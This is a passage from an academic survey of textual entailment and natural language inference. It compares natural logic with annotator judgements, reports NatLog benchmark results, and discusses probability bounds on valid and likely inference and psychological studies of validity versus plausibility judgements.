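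Textual entailment is also not *transitive*. T can textually entail a second text, which textually entails a third, without T textually entailing the third. Korman and colleagues take a theorem whose proof from the axioms needs at least a hundred steps, each following trivially from the one before. Each step textually entails the next, but the axioms do not textually entail the theorem, because a typical reader shown only the axioms and the theorem could not tell that one follows from the other. Korman and colleagues imagine someone who asks a search engine whether every non-prime whole number above 1 is a unique product of primes and gets back a page listing the axioms of set theory, which logically settle the question but don't help the person who asked it.

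The definition requires the reader to have a justification, so the existence of a proof is not enough. Korman and colleagues distinguish between there being a justification and a person's having one. If every news channel has reported that Smith was found guilty, there is a justification for believing it, but someone who has not seen the news doesn't have that justification.

The example does not establish how many steps are too many. Few people recognise the conclusion of *fesapo* as valid, although its derivation takes only four steps, so the limit may be low for untrained readers. The problem seldom arose in the challenges, whose pairs, as Cabrio and Magnini observe, generally involve no long chains of reasoning. It matters more for programs that build long inferences out of short ones. Every step of the proof is certain, so the chain fails only because readers cannot follow it unaided.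 Chains of merely likely inferences can also fail because doubt accumulates.

Finally, textual entailment is defeasible, because adding to a text can remove an entailment. Korman and colleagues give two examples. At the end of the children's book *The Giving Tree*, the narrator reports that the tree was happy and then adds "But not really". And "Bill is so responsible" entails on its own that Bill is responsible, but not when the preceding sentence says that he has once again forgotten to set his alarm and arrived late for a meeting.

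These examples are imperfect. Korman and colleagues assume that the sarcastic sentence states that Bill is irresponsible. If so, the longer text does not add information to the shorter one, because the same words now state something different. The passenger example is clearer. "Most of the passengers survived" entails that some died, but "Most of the passengers survived; in fact, all of them did" does not, even though "most of the passengers survived" means the same in both.

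A contradiction in the text does not always cancel an inference. Suppose a witness testifies that she and the suspect were at a friend's house at 7:30 one evening, and later that they were at the gym at that same time. According to Korman and colleagues, the transcript still textually entails that they were at the friend's house, because the witness meant that sentence literally, even if it was a mistake or a lie. By the same reasoning, it entails that they were at the gym. A reader who notices the conflict may believe neither statement. Under strict implication, with the added premise that nobody can be in two places at once, the transcript would entail any statement, including that El Paso is the capital of Texas.

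## Where natural logic and readers give different answers

Natural logic assigns a pair of sentences one of seven relations, while annotators choose from two or three labels. MacCartney and Manning group the relations so that the answers can be compared. Equivalence and forward entailment count as entailment, negation and alternation count as contradiction, and reverse entailment, cover and independence count as neutral.

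### From seven relations to three labels

The table shows the label for each relation, and how it changes if one swaps the two sentences or denies the premise.

| Relation | Premise; hypothesis | Label | Sentences swapped | Premise denied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| equivalence | It is a couch; it is a sofa | entailment | entailment | contradiction |
| forward entailment | It is a crow; it is a bird | entailment | neutral | neutral |
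| reverse entailment | It is European; it is French | neutral | entailment | contradiction |
| negation | It is human; it is nonhuman | contradiction | contradiction | entailment |
| alternation | It is a cat; it is a dog | contradiction | contradiction | neutral |
| cover | It is an animal; it is nonhuman | neutral | neutral | entailment |
| independence | It is hungry; it is a hippo | neutral | neutral | neutral |

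A single label does not identify which of the seven relations holds between two sentences. If an annotator labels a pair as entailment, the sentences may mean the same thing, or the premise may be more specific. Labeling the swapped pair as well distinguishes these two cases, but not negation from alternation or cover from independence. Combining the original label with one for the pair with its premise negated distinguishes all seven. For example, "It is not an animal" entails "It is nonhuman", which shows cover, whereas "It is not hungry" neither entails nor contradicts "It is a hippo", which shows independence.

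These distinctions matter when one inference builds on another. The proof that Stimpy the cat is not a poodle went through the sentence "Stimpy is a dog", which contradicts both "Stimpy is a cat" and "Stimpy is not a dog". The proof worked because the first contradiction was an alternation and the second a negation. If we knew only that both were contradictions, nothing would follow about how the other two sentences relate, since "Stimpy is a cat" and "Stimpy is a hamster" also both contradict "Stimpy is a dog". Of the nine ways to chain two labels, only two have a fixed result: entailment followed by entailment gives entailment, and entailment followed by contradiction gives contradiction. With the seven relations, 32 of the 49 chains have a fixed result.

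The neutral label causes the most trouble when comparing natural logic with readers, because it covers everything that is neither certain nor impossible. Given that Tina is a brown bird, natural logic labels both "Tina can fly" and "Tina weighs a hundred kilos" neutral, but many readers would call the first an entailment and the second a contradiction.

### NatLog on two test sets

MacCartney and Manning ran NatLog, their program for the seven relations, on two test sets with different standards for what follows. FraCaS is a collection of 346 textbook-style problems from a project in computational semantics in the mid-1990s, and its answers are strict. "At most ten commissioners spend time at home" entails "At most ten commissioners spend a lot of time at home", while "Smith believed that ITEL had won the contract in 1992" leaves open whether ITEL won it. NatLog takes only one premise at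 a time, which left 183 problems. MacCartney (2012) gives the breakdown:

| Correct answer | NatLog: entailment | NatLog: contradiction | NatLog: neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| entailment (102) | 67 | 4 | 31 |
| contradiction (21) | 1 | 16 | 4 |
| neutral (60) | 7 | 7 | 46 |

NatLog got 129 problems right, an accuracy of 70%, compared with 56% for answering "entailment" every time. Its precision of 89% covers only its entailment answers, of which 67 out of 75 were right. Its contradiction answers were much less reliable, with 16 out of 27 right. Its most common error was to answer "neutral" for a real entailment, which is expected because the method falls back on independence when it loses information.

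NatLog's accuracy depended heavily on the topic. It got 43 of the 44 quantifier problems right but only 24% of those about ellipsis (leaving out words the reader has to supply), which it isn't designed to handle. Its accuracy was 87% on the five sections best suited to natural logic, which contain about 60% of the problems.

NatLog was only 59% accurate on the third RTE challenge (RTE3), which has 800 test pairs split almost evenly between two labels. It marked about a quarter of the pairs as entailment and was correct on about 70% of those. The best system in the challenge reached 80% accuracy, and the systems below the top two averaged about 60%.

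The drop from 70% to 59% does not measure the difference between strict inference and readers' judgements, because the two test sets differ in too many other ways. RTE3 premises average 35 words, compared with 11 in FraCaS, and use the vocabulary of real text. Many RTE3 pairs depend on paraphrases such as "Eve was let go" and "Eve lost her job", which NatLog cannot recognise.

Long chains of edits cause many errors on their own. MacCartney found that NatLog typically failed on true entailments that needed more than five edits. It labeled all but one or two of the edits as equivalence or forward entailment, but treated some inserted word as new information. Joining the relations then gave independence, so the answer was "no". One wrongly labeled edit can make the final answer wrong, whichever definition of entailment the annotators used.

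MacCartney and Manning also added NatLog to Stanford's broader RTE system, which aligns the two texts and scores how well they match, and reported a gain of 4 points. MacCartney's later figures show a slightly smaller gain, from 60.5% to 63.6%, or 25 more correct pairs out of 800. This suggests that handling quantifiers and negation helps with some pairs that matching gets wrong. But a program that only compared the words of the two texts, ignoring their order, scored 63.0%, and adding NatLog to it gained just three pairs.

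### Pairs with two verdicts

Individual pairs show more clearly where the definitions differ. In *Most babies are little and most problems are huge* (2016), Pavlick and Callison-Burch observe that older test sets mostly captured logic and word meaning, while newer ones increasingly rely on common-sense knowledge of scenes and events. In their example from SICK, the annotators accepted that two dogs running along a beach are playing there, but Pavlick and Callison-Burch point out that the dogs could be running from a bear.

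The table lists this pair and seven others. The strict label is the one natural logic gives if its information about each word is correct.

| Premise | Hypothesis | Strict label | Readers or guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 people were killed in a train accident near London | 27 people died in a train accident | entailment | not entailment (guidelines of the fifth RTE challenge) |
| Most of the passengers survived | Some of the passengers died | neutral | entailment |
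| Yemen is an Arab, Islamic and independent sovereign state | The national language of Yemen is Arabic | neutral | entailment (first RTE challenge) |
| A couple of white dogs are running along a beach | Two dogs are playing on the beach | neutral | entailment (SICK) |
| Kane Williamson was able to deliver | Kane Williamson delivered | neutral | entailment |
| He took part in a mock debate | He took part in a debate | neutral | entailment |
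| Bush travels to Michigan to make remarks on the economy | Bush travels to Michigan to make remarks on the Japanese economy | neutral | contradiction |
| A boat sank in the Pacific | A boat sank in the Atlantic | neutral | contradiction, if both describe one event |

Korman and colleagues discuss a pair from the guidelines of the fifth RTE challenge, in which the text says that 30 people died in a train accident and the hypothesis says that 27 did. They agree that 30 people cannot die without 27 people dying, and suggest that the guidelines reject the entailment because readers take the hypothesis to mean that only 27 died. The pair can get any of the three labels, depending on how it is read. If "27" means "at least 27", it is an entailment. If "27" means "exactly 27", it is a contradiction when both sentences are about the same accident, and neutral when the hypothesis could be about another.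 Rejecting the entailment makes practical sense, since someone who asks how many people died does not want the answer 27 when 30 did.

The passenger pair is neutral because its two sentences stand in the cover relation. They can both be true, but they cannot both be false, since if nobody died then everyone survived. So if it is false that most passengers survived, it validly follows that some died. Readers also infer that some died when they learn that most survived, but that inference is only an implicature.

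The sentences about Yemen are independent, and readers infer one from the other using what they know about Arab states. The two cases also differ in who is responsible for a mistake. A writer who says that most passengers survived, knowing that all of them did, has misled the reader, but a writer who called Yemen an Arab state would not have misled anyone if it turned out to have no national language.

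The pair about Williamson, a cricketer, comes from Karttunen's *From Natural Logic to Natural Reasoning* (2015). Strictly, saying that someone was able to do something leaves open whether they did it, as in "He was able to sin, but did not". But Karttunen finds that in the vast majority of real uses, "was able to" means "managed to". "Did not prevent" is similar. "The language barrier did not prevent us from having a few laughs together" doesn't strictly imply that anyone laughed, but the writer surely wants to convey that they did.

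Karttunen calls these *soft inferences*, because the speaker can cancel them. Some depend on why people say things. "I didn't mean to hurt your feelings" suggests that the speaker did hurt them, because people say this to excuse a bad result. That conclusion doesn't follow from any logical property of "mean to".

### Contradictions that assume one event

"A boat sank in the Pacific" and "A boat sank in the Atlantic" can both be true, since they may be about different boats. Natural logic gives this answer because "a" works like "some", which turns the alternation between "in the Pacific" and "in the Atlantic" into independence. With "the boat", the alternation remains and the sentences contradict each other, at least if the boat sank only once.

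Samuel Bowman and colleagues discussed this example when they released the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI) in 2015. Annotators will call the pair a contradiction if they assume that both sentences describe the same event, and neutral otherwise. Neither policy works well for arbitrary sentences. Assuming that every pair describes one event makes a sentence about a judge's appointment contradict a sentence about somebody's lunch. Without that assumption, contradictions become rare and mostly involve sweeping statements such as "No boat has ever sunk".

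SNLI avoids the problem by tying both sentences to one photograph. Workers saw only the photograph's caption and wrote three new ones: one definitely true of the photograph, one that might be true, and one definitely false. Two captions can then contradict each other even if both could be true at once in different places.

"A dog is asleep" and "A dog is not asleep" are strictly neutral, because one dog may be asleep while another is awake. (Their relation is cover, because "a" turns negation into cover.) As captions of one photograph with one dog in it, they contradict each other. The one-event assumption in effect replaces "a dog" in the hypothesis with "the dog". Captions typically introduce people and animals with "a" or a number, so a program that followed the projection rules exactly would label many of SNLI's contradictions neutral.

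### Adding and removing adjectives

By default, natural logic treats removing an adjective as forward entailment and adding one as reverse entailment. Pavlick and Callison-Burch tested this on readers with pairs of sentences that differ by one adjective, which avoids most of the problems with RTE3.

They used four kinds of text: news, image captions, online debates and fiction. In each, they picked the 100 nouns that occurred with the largest number of different adjectives, then the ten most frequent adjectives for each noun. They looked for sentences in which the noun occurred without an adjective and added one, skipping sentences with obvious downward words. In a pilot study, they had instead used sentences that already contained the adjective, but the rest of the sentence often made it redundant. For example, a sentence that mentions "investor confidence" already makes it clear that "the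 U.S. system" is the financial system.

Three paid online workers judged each pair on a five-point scale from definite contradiction to definite entailment. They had to assume the premise was true and say how likely the hypothesis was to be true as well or to describe "the same scenario". Pavlick and Callison-Burch removed pairs that made no sense to at least one worker or on which no two workers agreed, which left 5,560. New workers judged a tenth of the pairs again, and their scores had a correlation of 0.77 with the original ones. Combining the judgements for adding and removing the same adjective shows which relation readers see between, say, "beach" and "sandy beach".

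In image captions, the default held for the vast majority of adjectives. In the other texts, readers often thought the adjective added nothing new. In the online debates, they judged 36% of the phrases equivalent to the bare noun.

Readers accepted an added adjective mainly when it described a typical example of the noun, as in going from "beach" to "sandy beach" or from "baby" to "little baby". They also tended to assume that whatever people mention is real and important. Unless told otherwise, they took an answer to be correct and a problem to be current, and even huge. The noun matters as much as the adjective. Someone who has a baby probably has a little baby, but "little control" doesn't follow from "control" because it means hardly any control.

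An added adjective sometimes follows from the rest of the sentence. If an attack killed at least 12 civilians, it was a deadly attack. This inference is valid, but natural logic does not capture it because its default for an added adjective does not depend on the verb "killed".

About 5% of the pairs fit none of the seven relations because readers saw a contradiction when the adjective was added and an entailment when it was removed, as with Bush's remarks in Michigan. No two nonempty sets are related in this way, since if every X is a Y, some Y is an X. The one-event assumption could explain these judgments. If both sentences report the same visit, readers take "the economy" to be the American one, which rules out remarks on the Japanese economy. But readers who start with the Japanese economy readily agree that it is an economy.

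The default still does well overall, since only about 15% of the additions counted as entailment in a version of the data with two labels. Pavlick and Callison-Burch conclude that these inferences depend too much on context for a program to look them up in a word list. Yet one of their baselines, which did little more than look up each adjective's most common answer in the training data, was right for 92% of the test pairs. Always answering "not entailment" would have scored about 85%, and people agreed with each other 93% of the time. However, the test set left out pairs with an average score between "unsure" and "likely", where context may matter most.

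In *So-Called Non-Subsective Adjectives* (2016), Pavlick and Callison-Burch then tested adjectives for which the default is supposed to fail, such as "alleged" (independence in natural logic) and "fake" (alternation). They found ten news sentences for each of 60 such adjectives and had five workers judge each pair. As a control, they used 100 randomly chosen phrases, which contained mostly ordinary adjectives.

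| Type of adjective | Removing it: expected | Removing it: found | Adding it: expected | Adding it: found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary ("red") | entailment | entailment in 96% of cases | neutral | neutral in 73% of cases |
| "alleged", "expected" | neutral | entailment in 80% of cases | neutral | mostly neutral |
| "fake", "mock" | contradiction | surprisingly often entailment | contradiction | often contradiction |

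Readers were not necessarily careless about "alleged". In one of the sentences, Swiss officials have launched an investigation into a man's alleged role in something. An investigation into his alleged role is an investigation into his role, whether or not he had one. Likewise, a plan to deal with an expected surge in unemployment is a plan to deal with a surge in unemployment. These results seem to call for better projection rules for words such as "investigation", not necessarily a looser notion of entailment.

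The results for "fake" are more puzzling. Readers judged that a fake ID is an ID, but that an ID is not a fake ID, although exclusion should hold in both directions. Pavlick and Callison-Burch suggest, without testing it, that the second judgment reflects an implicature rather than a contradiction. Anyone who knows that an ID is fake should say so, so the plain word "ID" suggests a genuine one. This fits the view, defended by Partee and other linguists, that "gun" can cover fake guns as well as real ones. Otherwise it would be odd to ask whether a gun is real or fake. On this view, natural logic's word list is wrong and should mark "fake gun" as forward-entailing "gun".

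That correction does not work for every noun. Readers agreed that someone who took part in a mock debate took part in a debate, but not that a prisoner who had been through a mock execution had been through an execution. A mock debate still has arguments in it, but a mock execution leaves out the killing, which is the most important part of an execution. The right entry for "mock" therefore depends on the noun and on which of its properties are relevant in the sentence.

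In both studies, people judged whether a statement about a fake ID would also be true of an ID, not whether a fake ID is an ID. The results are better evidence of which inferences people accept than of what belongs to which set.

### What "not lucky to" implies

Natural logic handles "manage to" and "refuse to" by looking up each verb's signature. Adjectives such as "lucky", "clever" and "stupid" seem as if they should work the same way. "Kim was lucky to have a well-paying job" implies that Kim had one, but "Kim was not lucky to have a well-paying job" could mean either that Kim had the job and this was not luck, or that Kim wasn't lucky enough to have one.

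In *Three ways of not being lucky*, Karttunen (2014) reports how paid online workers answered when asked whether Kim had the job. Between 34 and 54 people judged each sentence.

| Sentence | Had it | Did not have it | Could not decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim was lucky to have a well-paying job | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Kim was not lucky to have a well-paying job | 17% | 78% | 6% |
| Kim was lucky to have a badly paid job | 91% | 4% | 6% |
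| Kim was not lucky to have a badly paid job | 73% | 16% | 11% |

The two negated sentences have the same grammar and adjective, yet most people drew opposite conclusions from them. The difference is that having a well-paying job is lucky and having a badly paid one is not. "Clever" shows the same pattern. When someone "was not clever to choose the best piece", 64% of people concluded that he did not choose it. With "the worst piece", only 10% did, and 80% concluded that he chose it.

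Annie Zaenen, who worked with Karttunen on the experiments, proposed that people look for a coherent interpretation. If wasting money is stupid, it makes little sense to say that Kim wasted money and was not stupid to do so. So most people who hear that Kim was not stupid to waste money conclude that Kim did not waste any.

Karttunen's group ran seven experiments with more than 900 people and about twenty adjectives. They included cases they expected to favor neither answer, such as taking the middle piece. In these cases, about three times as many people said the event had happened as said it had not, although the split was nearly even for "lucky". Karttunen took this as evidence for two groups of speakers with different conventions, but admitted that "dialect" might be too strong a word.

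Neutral examples were also hard to find. The group had assumed that going to San Francisco and living in Europe were neutral, but the answers suggested that the workers considered San Francisco lucky and Europe unlucky. Other linguists have since argued from their own experiments that these adjectives are not ambiguous, and that the interpretation depends on what listeners already take for granted.

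A fixed signature for "be lucky to" is not enough. When people conclude that Kim had no well-paying job, they treat the phrase like "manage to". When they conclude that Kim did have the badly paid job, they treat it as factive, like "admit that", for which none of the seven relations is right. To select the right reading, a program would need information about whether people want such a job. Zaenen and Karttunen, in *Veridicity annotation in the lexicon* (2013), likewise found that more features of the context influence judgements about factive adjectives than linguists generally assume.

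In the future tense, "lucky" can even reverse the meaning of an affirmative sentence. "You will be lucky to ever get any return on your investments" is a warning that you probably won't. It contains "ever" and "any", which normally need a downward position, although no negative word creates one. "You will be lucky to avoid a jail sentence" is usually a similar warning, but beginning it with "At least" makes it a consolation, and the listener expects to stay out of jail.

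In *Limits of Natural Logic* (2015), Karttunen lists four things the classical framework does not cover: presuppositions, soft inferences, the effect of opinion on adjectives such as "clever", and the double meaning of "will be lucky to". All of them can depend on opinions about the world, on what people believe, or on what the speaker seems to want to convey. He therefore wants to build natural logic into a broader theory of "natural reasoning", while keeping its rules, which he considers very well suited to computers. He leaves open how a program should combine these rules with guesses about a speaker's intentions, and calls this the main challenge.

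## Valid inference and likely inference

A program that combined Karttunen's rules with guesses about what speakers mean would use both valid and likely steps in the same argument. Mixing them is hard because doubts about the premises, new information and long chains of inference affect the two kinds of step differently.

### Valid arguments from doubtful premises

In *The Logic of Uncertainty*, Edgington (1995) gives the example of a student, John, who reads a notice saying that either Dullard or Bright will give this week's logic lecture. John meets Bright hurrying off to an appointment, concludes that Dullard must be lecturing, and goes to the pub. His argument is valid, but the notice could be wrong, or Bright could be lying. How sure can John be of his conclusion?

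Let u, the *uncertainty* of a sentence, be the probability that it is false. If premises A₁ to Aₙ validly imply C, then

u(C) ≤ u(A₁) + … + u(Aₙ).

The conclusion can be false only if at least one premise is false, and the probability of that is at most the sum of the premises' uncertainties. If John is 99% sure of each of the two premises, he should be at least 98% sure that Dullard is lecturing. With ten such premises, the minimum would be 90%. Edgington credits the philosopher Ernest Adams with first recognizing the importance of this result. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013), Patrick Suppes first proved it in 1966, thirteen years before his proof system for English.

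The bound covers arguments that are valid because of what their words mean, so it applies to natural logic. If a proof relies on a premise that is certain and ten dictionary entries that are each 99% certain, the conclusion is at least 90% certain.

The conclusion of a valid argument can be no more uncertain than the sum of its premises' uncertainties. Adams and Levine, in *On the Uncertainties Transmitted from Premises to Conclusions in Deductive Inferences*, show that the conclusion can be exactly that uncertain when the argument needs every premise. This happens when no two premises are ever false together. The bound can be lower if the conclusion would still follow without some of the premises. In their example, 629 of the 1,000 people in a telephone survey say they are Democrats. Suppose each answer has a 1% chance of being wrong. The answers jointly entail that exactly 629 of the people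 are Democrats, but the thousand uncertainties add up to 10, so the bound guarantees nothing. The answers also entail that at least 600 are Democrats, which can be false only if at least 30 of the 629 are wrong. A refined version of the bound therefore divides each of the 629 uncertainties by 30, which gives 629 × 0.01 / 30, or about 0.21, so the weaker conclusion is at least 79% certain.

A statistician would normally assume that the errors are independent and get a far higher figure. Adams and Levine leave that assumption out because they regard it as inductive, and including it would bring a likely inference into a calculation about valid ones.

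Only valid arguments have this guarantee. For arguments built with "and", "or" and "not", the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a theorem that an argument is valid exactly when the bound holds for every way of assigning probabilities, so even a persuasive invalid argument must break it under some assignment. Edgington gives two examples. If you are 90% sure that Mary will get a higher mark than John, and 80% sure that John will get a higher mark than Sue, you must be at least 70% sure that Mary will get a higher mark than Sue. But if the three play each other at tennis, and you are 90% sure that Mary will beat John and 80% sure that John will beat Sue, you can consistently think that Mary has no chance against Sue, because each of the three could win one match.

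Sentences with "if" need separate treatment. *Logic of Conditionals* (Adams, 1965) considers someone who expects John on the 10 o'clock plane and concludes that if John is not on that plane, he will be on the 11 o'clock one. Elementary logic takes the conclusion to mean only that John will be on one plane or the other, so the argument is valid and the bound holds. But a listener is more likely to wonder how probable it is that John will be on the 11 o'clock plane supposing he misses the earlier one, and that probability could be close to zero. For this reason, Adams and Levine restrict their results to sentences without conditionals.

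### Chaining likely steps

Suppose there are 1,000 birds, of which 950 fly and 10 are penguins.

| Inference | Birds it is right about | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| penguin, so bird | 10 of 10 | 1 |
| bird, so flies | 950 of 1,000 | 0.95 |
| penguin, so flies | 0 of 10 | 0 |

If Adams's bound applied to these steps, the third line would have a probability of at least 0.95. Making the second step more reliable does not solve the problem, because even if 990 of the 1,000 birds fly and the step is right 99% of the time, the ten exceptions can still be the ten penguins. At any standard short of certainty, a small enough group can consist entirely of exceptions.

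A valid step can safely follow a likely one, but not precede it. In "Tina is a bird, so she flies, so she can leave the ground", the second step adds no uncertainty, because everything that flies can leave the ground. In "Tina is a penguin, so she is a bird, so she flies", the first step is valid but discards the fact that Tina is a penguin, and the 95% figure used in the second step describes birds in general.

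If the probability of each step in a chain of inferences takes account of everything earlier in the chain, the product of these probabilities is the probability that every step is right. The final hypothesis is guaranteed to be at least that probable, since it might still be true for some other reason if a step fails. In the simplest case the steps are independent, so the earlier steps make no difference to how reliable the later ones are. Ten independent steps at 0.9 have a probability of 0.9¹⁰, about 0.35, of all being right.

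A valid argument from ten premises, each with probability 0.9, has no better guarantee, because the premises' uncertainties add up to 1. If each premise or step has probability 0.99, both figures are about 0.90. But the valid argument guarantees that figure however its premises are related, while the chain of likely steps reaches it only under an assumption that fails in the penguin example.

One could try to replace every likely inference with a valid one by adding premises. For example, "Tina flies" follows validly from "Tina is a bird" and "either Tina is not a bird or she flies". *Uncertain Inferences and Uncertain Conclusions* confirms that one can in principle move all the uncertainty into the premises, but argues that people do not reason that way. The added premise is also still uncertain. Its probability is 0.95 for a bird picked at random and 0 for a penguin, so someone who learns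 that Tina is a penguin has to withdraw it.

### Adding to the premise

Strengthening the premise never undoes a valid inference, because it only narrows the set of situations to consider. But it can raise or lower the probability of a conclusion that is merely likely, and the original probability alone does not determine how it will change. Among the 1,000 birds, "Tina is a bird" makes "Tina flies" 95% likely. Adding that she is a penguin reduces this to zero, while adding that she is a healthy adult swift raises it almost to certainty.

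The penguin chain fails for the same reason, since going from "penguin" to "flies" by way of "bird" replaces "bird" with the more specific "penguin" in the premise of a likely inference. Natural logic allows a more specific premise or a more general hypothesis, but only the more general hypothesis is safe in likely inference.

One also cannot always combine likely hypotheses. Two hypotheses may each be 90% likely while their conjunction is only 80% likely, so a reader who accepts anything above 85% would accept each hypothesis but not their conjunction. The conjunction can even be impossible, as in a raffle, where every ticket is almost certain to lose but one of them wins.

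An extra premise can also make an argument from examples seem stronger to people in some cases and weaker in others. Blok and Gentner, in *Reasoning from shared structure*, set out to explain why. Wallmann and Kleiter, in *Degradation in Probability Logic*, study the mathematics of argument forms in which more premises give less precise conclusions. Even a short argument may fix the probability of its conclusion only within a range. If you are 90% sure that an animal is a bird, and 95% sure that it flies supposing it is one, the probability that it flies lies between 85.5% and 95.5%. The range arises because the premises don't give the probability that it flies if it isn't a bird.

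### Do people use one scale or two?

This leaves open how people judge arguments. They might place all arguments on a single scale of strength and call those near the top valid. Or they might have separate ways of judging whether a conclusion must be true and whether it is plausible.

Rips (2001), in *Two Kinds of Reasoning*, tested this by giving the same arguments to different groups. Some groups judged whether the conclusion necessarily followed, and others how plausible the premises made it. Two of the arguments were:

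- Jill rolls in the mud and Jill gets clean, so Jill rolls in the mud.
- Jill rolls in the mud, so Jill rolls in the mud and Jill gets dirty.

The first argument is valid, though its premise is odd. The second is invalid but fits common knowledge about mud. People judging validity said yes more often to arguments like the first, while people judging plausibility said yes more often to arguments like the second. Rips and Asmuth explain in *Mathematical Induction and Induction in Mathematics* that such reversals suggest more than one method of evaluating arguments, because on a single scale the stronger argument should get more yes answers to either question.

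Heit and Rotello (2005), in *Are There Two Kinds of Reasoning?*, suggested another explanation for this. People asked about plausibility may use more background knowledge, such as that mud makes people dirty, and so judge a different set of premises, possibly on the same scale. Heit and Rotello therefore replaced the events with letters, as in "Jill does D and Jill does R, so Jill does D". Forty students judged whether the premise necessarily made the conclusion true, and forty others judged whether it made the conclusion plausible. A second experiment, with 48 students in each group, used arguments about categories, such as "All birds have property C, so all robins have property C" and its invalid reverse.

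| | Asked if valid: valid arguments accepted | Asked if valid: invalid arguments accepted | Asked if plausible: valid arguments accepted | Asked if plausible: invalid arguments accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters | 89% | 22% | 93% | 55% |
| Categories | 92% | 24% | 88% | 57% |

Heit and Rotello measured how well each group told valid arguments from invalid ones using d′, the distance between the acceptance rates for valid and invalid arguments in standardized units. In the first experiment, d′ was 1.68 for validity and 0.93 for plausibility, and in the second it was 1.69 and 0.78. If "valid" simply set a higher bar on the same scale, d′ would have been the same for both questions, because moving the bar doesn't change how far apart the arguments are.

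In the second experiment, people accepted "All birds have property D, so all penguins have property D" slightly less often than the version about robins, even though the inference is certain. The rates were 89% against 94% when people judged validity, and 85% against 90% when they judged plausibility. Penguins are atypical birds, which is a good reason to doubt that they fly, but not to doubt that they have a property all birds have.

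Lassiter and Goodman (2012), in *How many kinds of reasoning?*, replied that a single scale can produce these results if the meanings of "necessary" and "plausible" are taken into account. In their model, an argument's strength is the probability p of its conclusion given its premises. Apart from a few random answers, the chance that someone agrees that the conclusion is "necessary", "likely" or "plausible" is p raised to a power specific to that word, with larger powers for stricter words. Strictness makes no difference when p is 1, since 1 raised to any power is 1, but it makes a large difference when p is in the middle of the scale. Using questions without such a word as the baseline, they estimated powers of 1.38 for "necessary" and 0.24 for "plausible", which turn a p of 0.5 into 0.38 and 0.85 respectively. A strict word therefore separates valid arguments from middling ones more sharply,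 which raises d′ without a second scale.

They tested the model on 507 people recruited online. Each judged 21 arguments about animals, most of them with conclusions such as "it is plausible that horses have enzyme X". The only difference between conditions was one word:

| | "necessary" | "plausible" |
|---|---|---|
| Valid arguments accepted | 82% | 94% |
| Invalid arguments accepted | 41% | 82% |
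| d′ | 1.15 | 0.63 |

Lassiter and Goodman also suggest that the mind might produce such powers by imagining a few situations in which the premises are true and saying yes if the conclusion is true in all of them. If the conclusion holds in 80% of such situations, a person who imagines one will say yes 80% of the time, while a person who imagines five will say yes only 33% of the time. People may simply imagine more situations when the word is "necessary". They would imagine fewer under time pressure, which fits Heit and Rotello's 2010 finding that hurried judgements of necessity look more like judgements of plausibility.

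The model accounts for the change in d′ better than for the two arguments about Jill. It predicts the same ranking of arguments for every word, so Rips's reversals need another explanation. Lassiter and Goodman set them aside, noting that neither they nor Heit and Rotello had found a similar effect. Heit and Rotello's suggestion about background knowledge could explain the reversals.

Later work has not ended the dispute. Stephens, Dunn and Hayes (2018), in *Are there two processes in reasoning?*, tested a large set of models against three collections of data. They rejected every testable model with two dimensions. The only model they did not reject had a single scale of strength and separate thresholds for the two questions. Hayes, Stephens and colleagues (2018), in *The dimensionality of reasoning*, ran three experiments and found the kinds of difference usually taken as evidence for two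 processes. Validity mattered more when people judged necessity, and believability mattered more when they judged plausibility. A single dimension still accounted for the results. Stephens, Matzke and Hayes (2019), in *Disappearing dissociations in experimental psychology*, argue that much of the support for two processes depends on strong statistical assumptions and disappears under more realistic ones. But Rotello, Heit and Kelly (2019), in *Do modals identify better models?*, ran three large experiments using Lassiter and Goodman's words and preferred a model with two dimensions, because the power model fit worst each time.

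There seems to be a fairly strong case against one particular single-scale model, but not against all such models. Even if people do judge validity and likelihood on a single scale, the two are still different properties of arguments. For anyone collecting entailment judgements, the more useful finding is that the answers depend heavily on the question. Changing one word doubled the acceptance of invalid arguments in Lassiter and Goodman's experiment, and students who had read a definition of validity still accepted more than a fifth of them.

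### Grading the likelihood

If annotators are going to judge likelihood anyway, a dataset can ask for it directly. Zhang, Duh and colleagues (2016), in *Ordinal Common-sense Inference*, replaced the usual labels with five grades:

| Grade | Premise | Hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| very likely | Sam bought a new clock | The clock runs |
| likely | Dave found an axe in his garage | A car is parked in the garage |
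| plausible | Tom was accidentally shot by his teammate in the army | The teammate dies |
| technically possible | Two friends were in a heated game of checkers | A person shoots the checkers |
| impossible | Some friends chose to swim in the ocean | The ocean is carbonated |

They distinguish these grades from a program's confidence in an ordinary label. Given the premise "A person flips a coin" and the hypothesis "That flip comes up heads", a program trained on ordinary labels should be completely confident that this is not an entailment. A program trained on the grades should be equally confident that the hypothesis is plausible. So a program's confidence that a pair is an entailment is not the probability of the hypothesis.

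Hypotheses for all five grades were hard to find because people leave many obvious facts unstated. People can agree that a dog is larger than a pencil, but they are unlikely to write this when asked for something about dogs. Writers also rarely mention that a person walking into a room is breathing. Zhang and colleagues therefore had programs write the hypotheses and people grade them. One method extracted statements from a large collection of news text, generalized them into templates such as "a person borrows ___ from a library", and filled these in with nouns from the premise. Another used a neural network trained on the entailment pairs in SNLI to write hypotheses.

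The scale separates the impossible from the unlikely, but it does not separate the certain from the very likely. Given that Tina is a brown bird, "Tina is a bird" can get no higher grade than "The clock runs" said of a new clock, although new clocks are sometimes broken. The grades therefore improve the study of likely inference but do not help identify valid inference. A later variant of the task, *uncertain NLI*, asks for a probability between 0 and 1. An answer of 1 can express certainty, but an annotator may use it to mean only "as good as certain", and a judgement of 0.95 about birds in general does not show whether the conclusion holds for penguins.

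*Defeasible NLI* tests the effect of new information instead. It supplies a premise p, a hypothesis h and an added sentence q, and asks whether q strengthens or weakens the hypothesis. For "Tina is a bird" and "Tina can fly", "Tina has just left her nest for the winter" is a strengthener and "Tina lives on the Antarctic ice" is a weakener. In terms of probability, q strengthens h when

P(h | p and q) > P(h | p).

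This is Glickman, Dagan and Koppel's condition for textual entailment with p already given, so here too an added sentence can strengthen a hypothesis that remains very improbable. Valid inferences have no strengtheners or weakeners, because their hypotheses already have probability 1 given the premise and no addition compatible with the premise can change that. A person or program that proposes a weakener for "Tina is a brown bird, so Tina is a bird" has mistaken a valid inference for a likely one.

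### NaturalLI: unsound steps at a price

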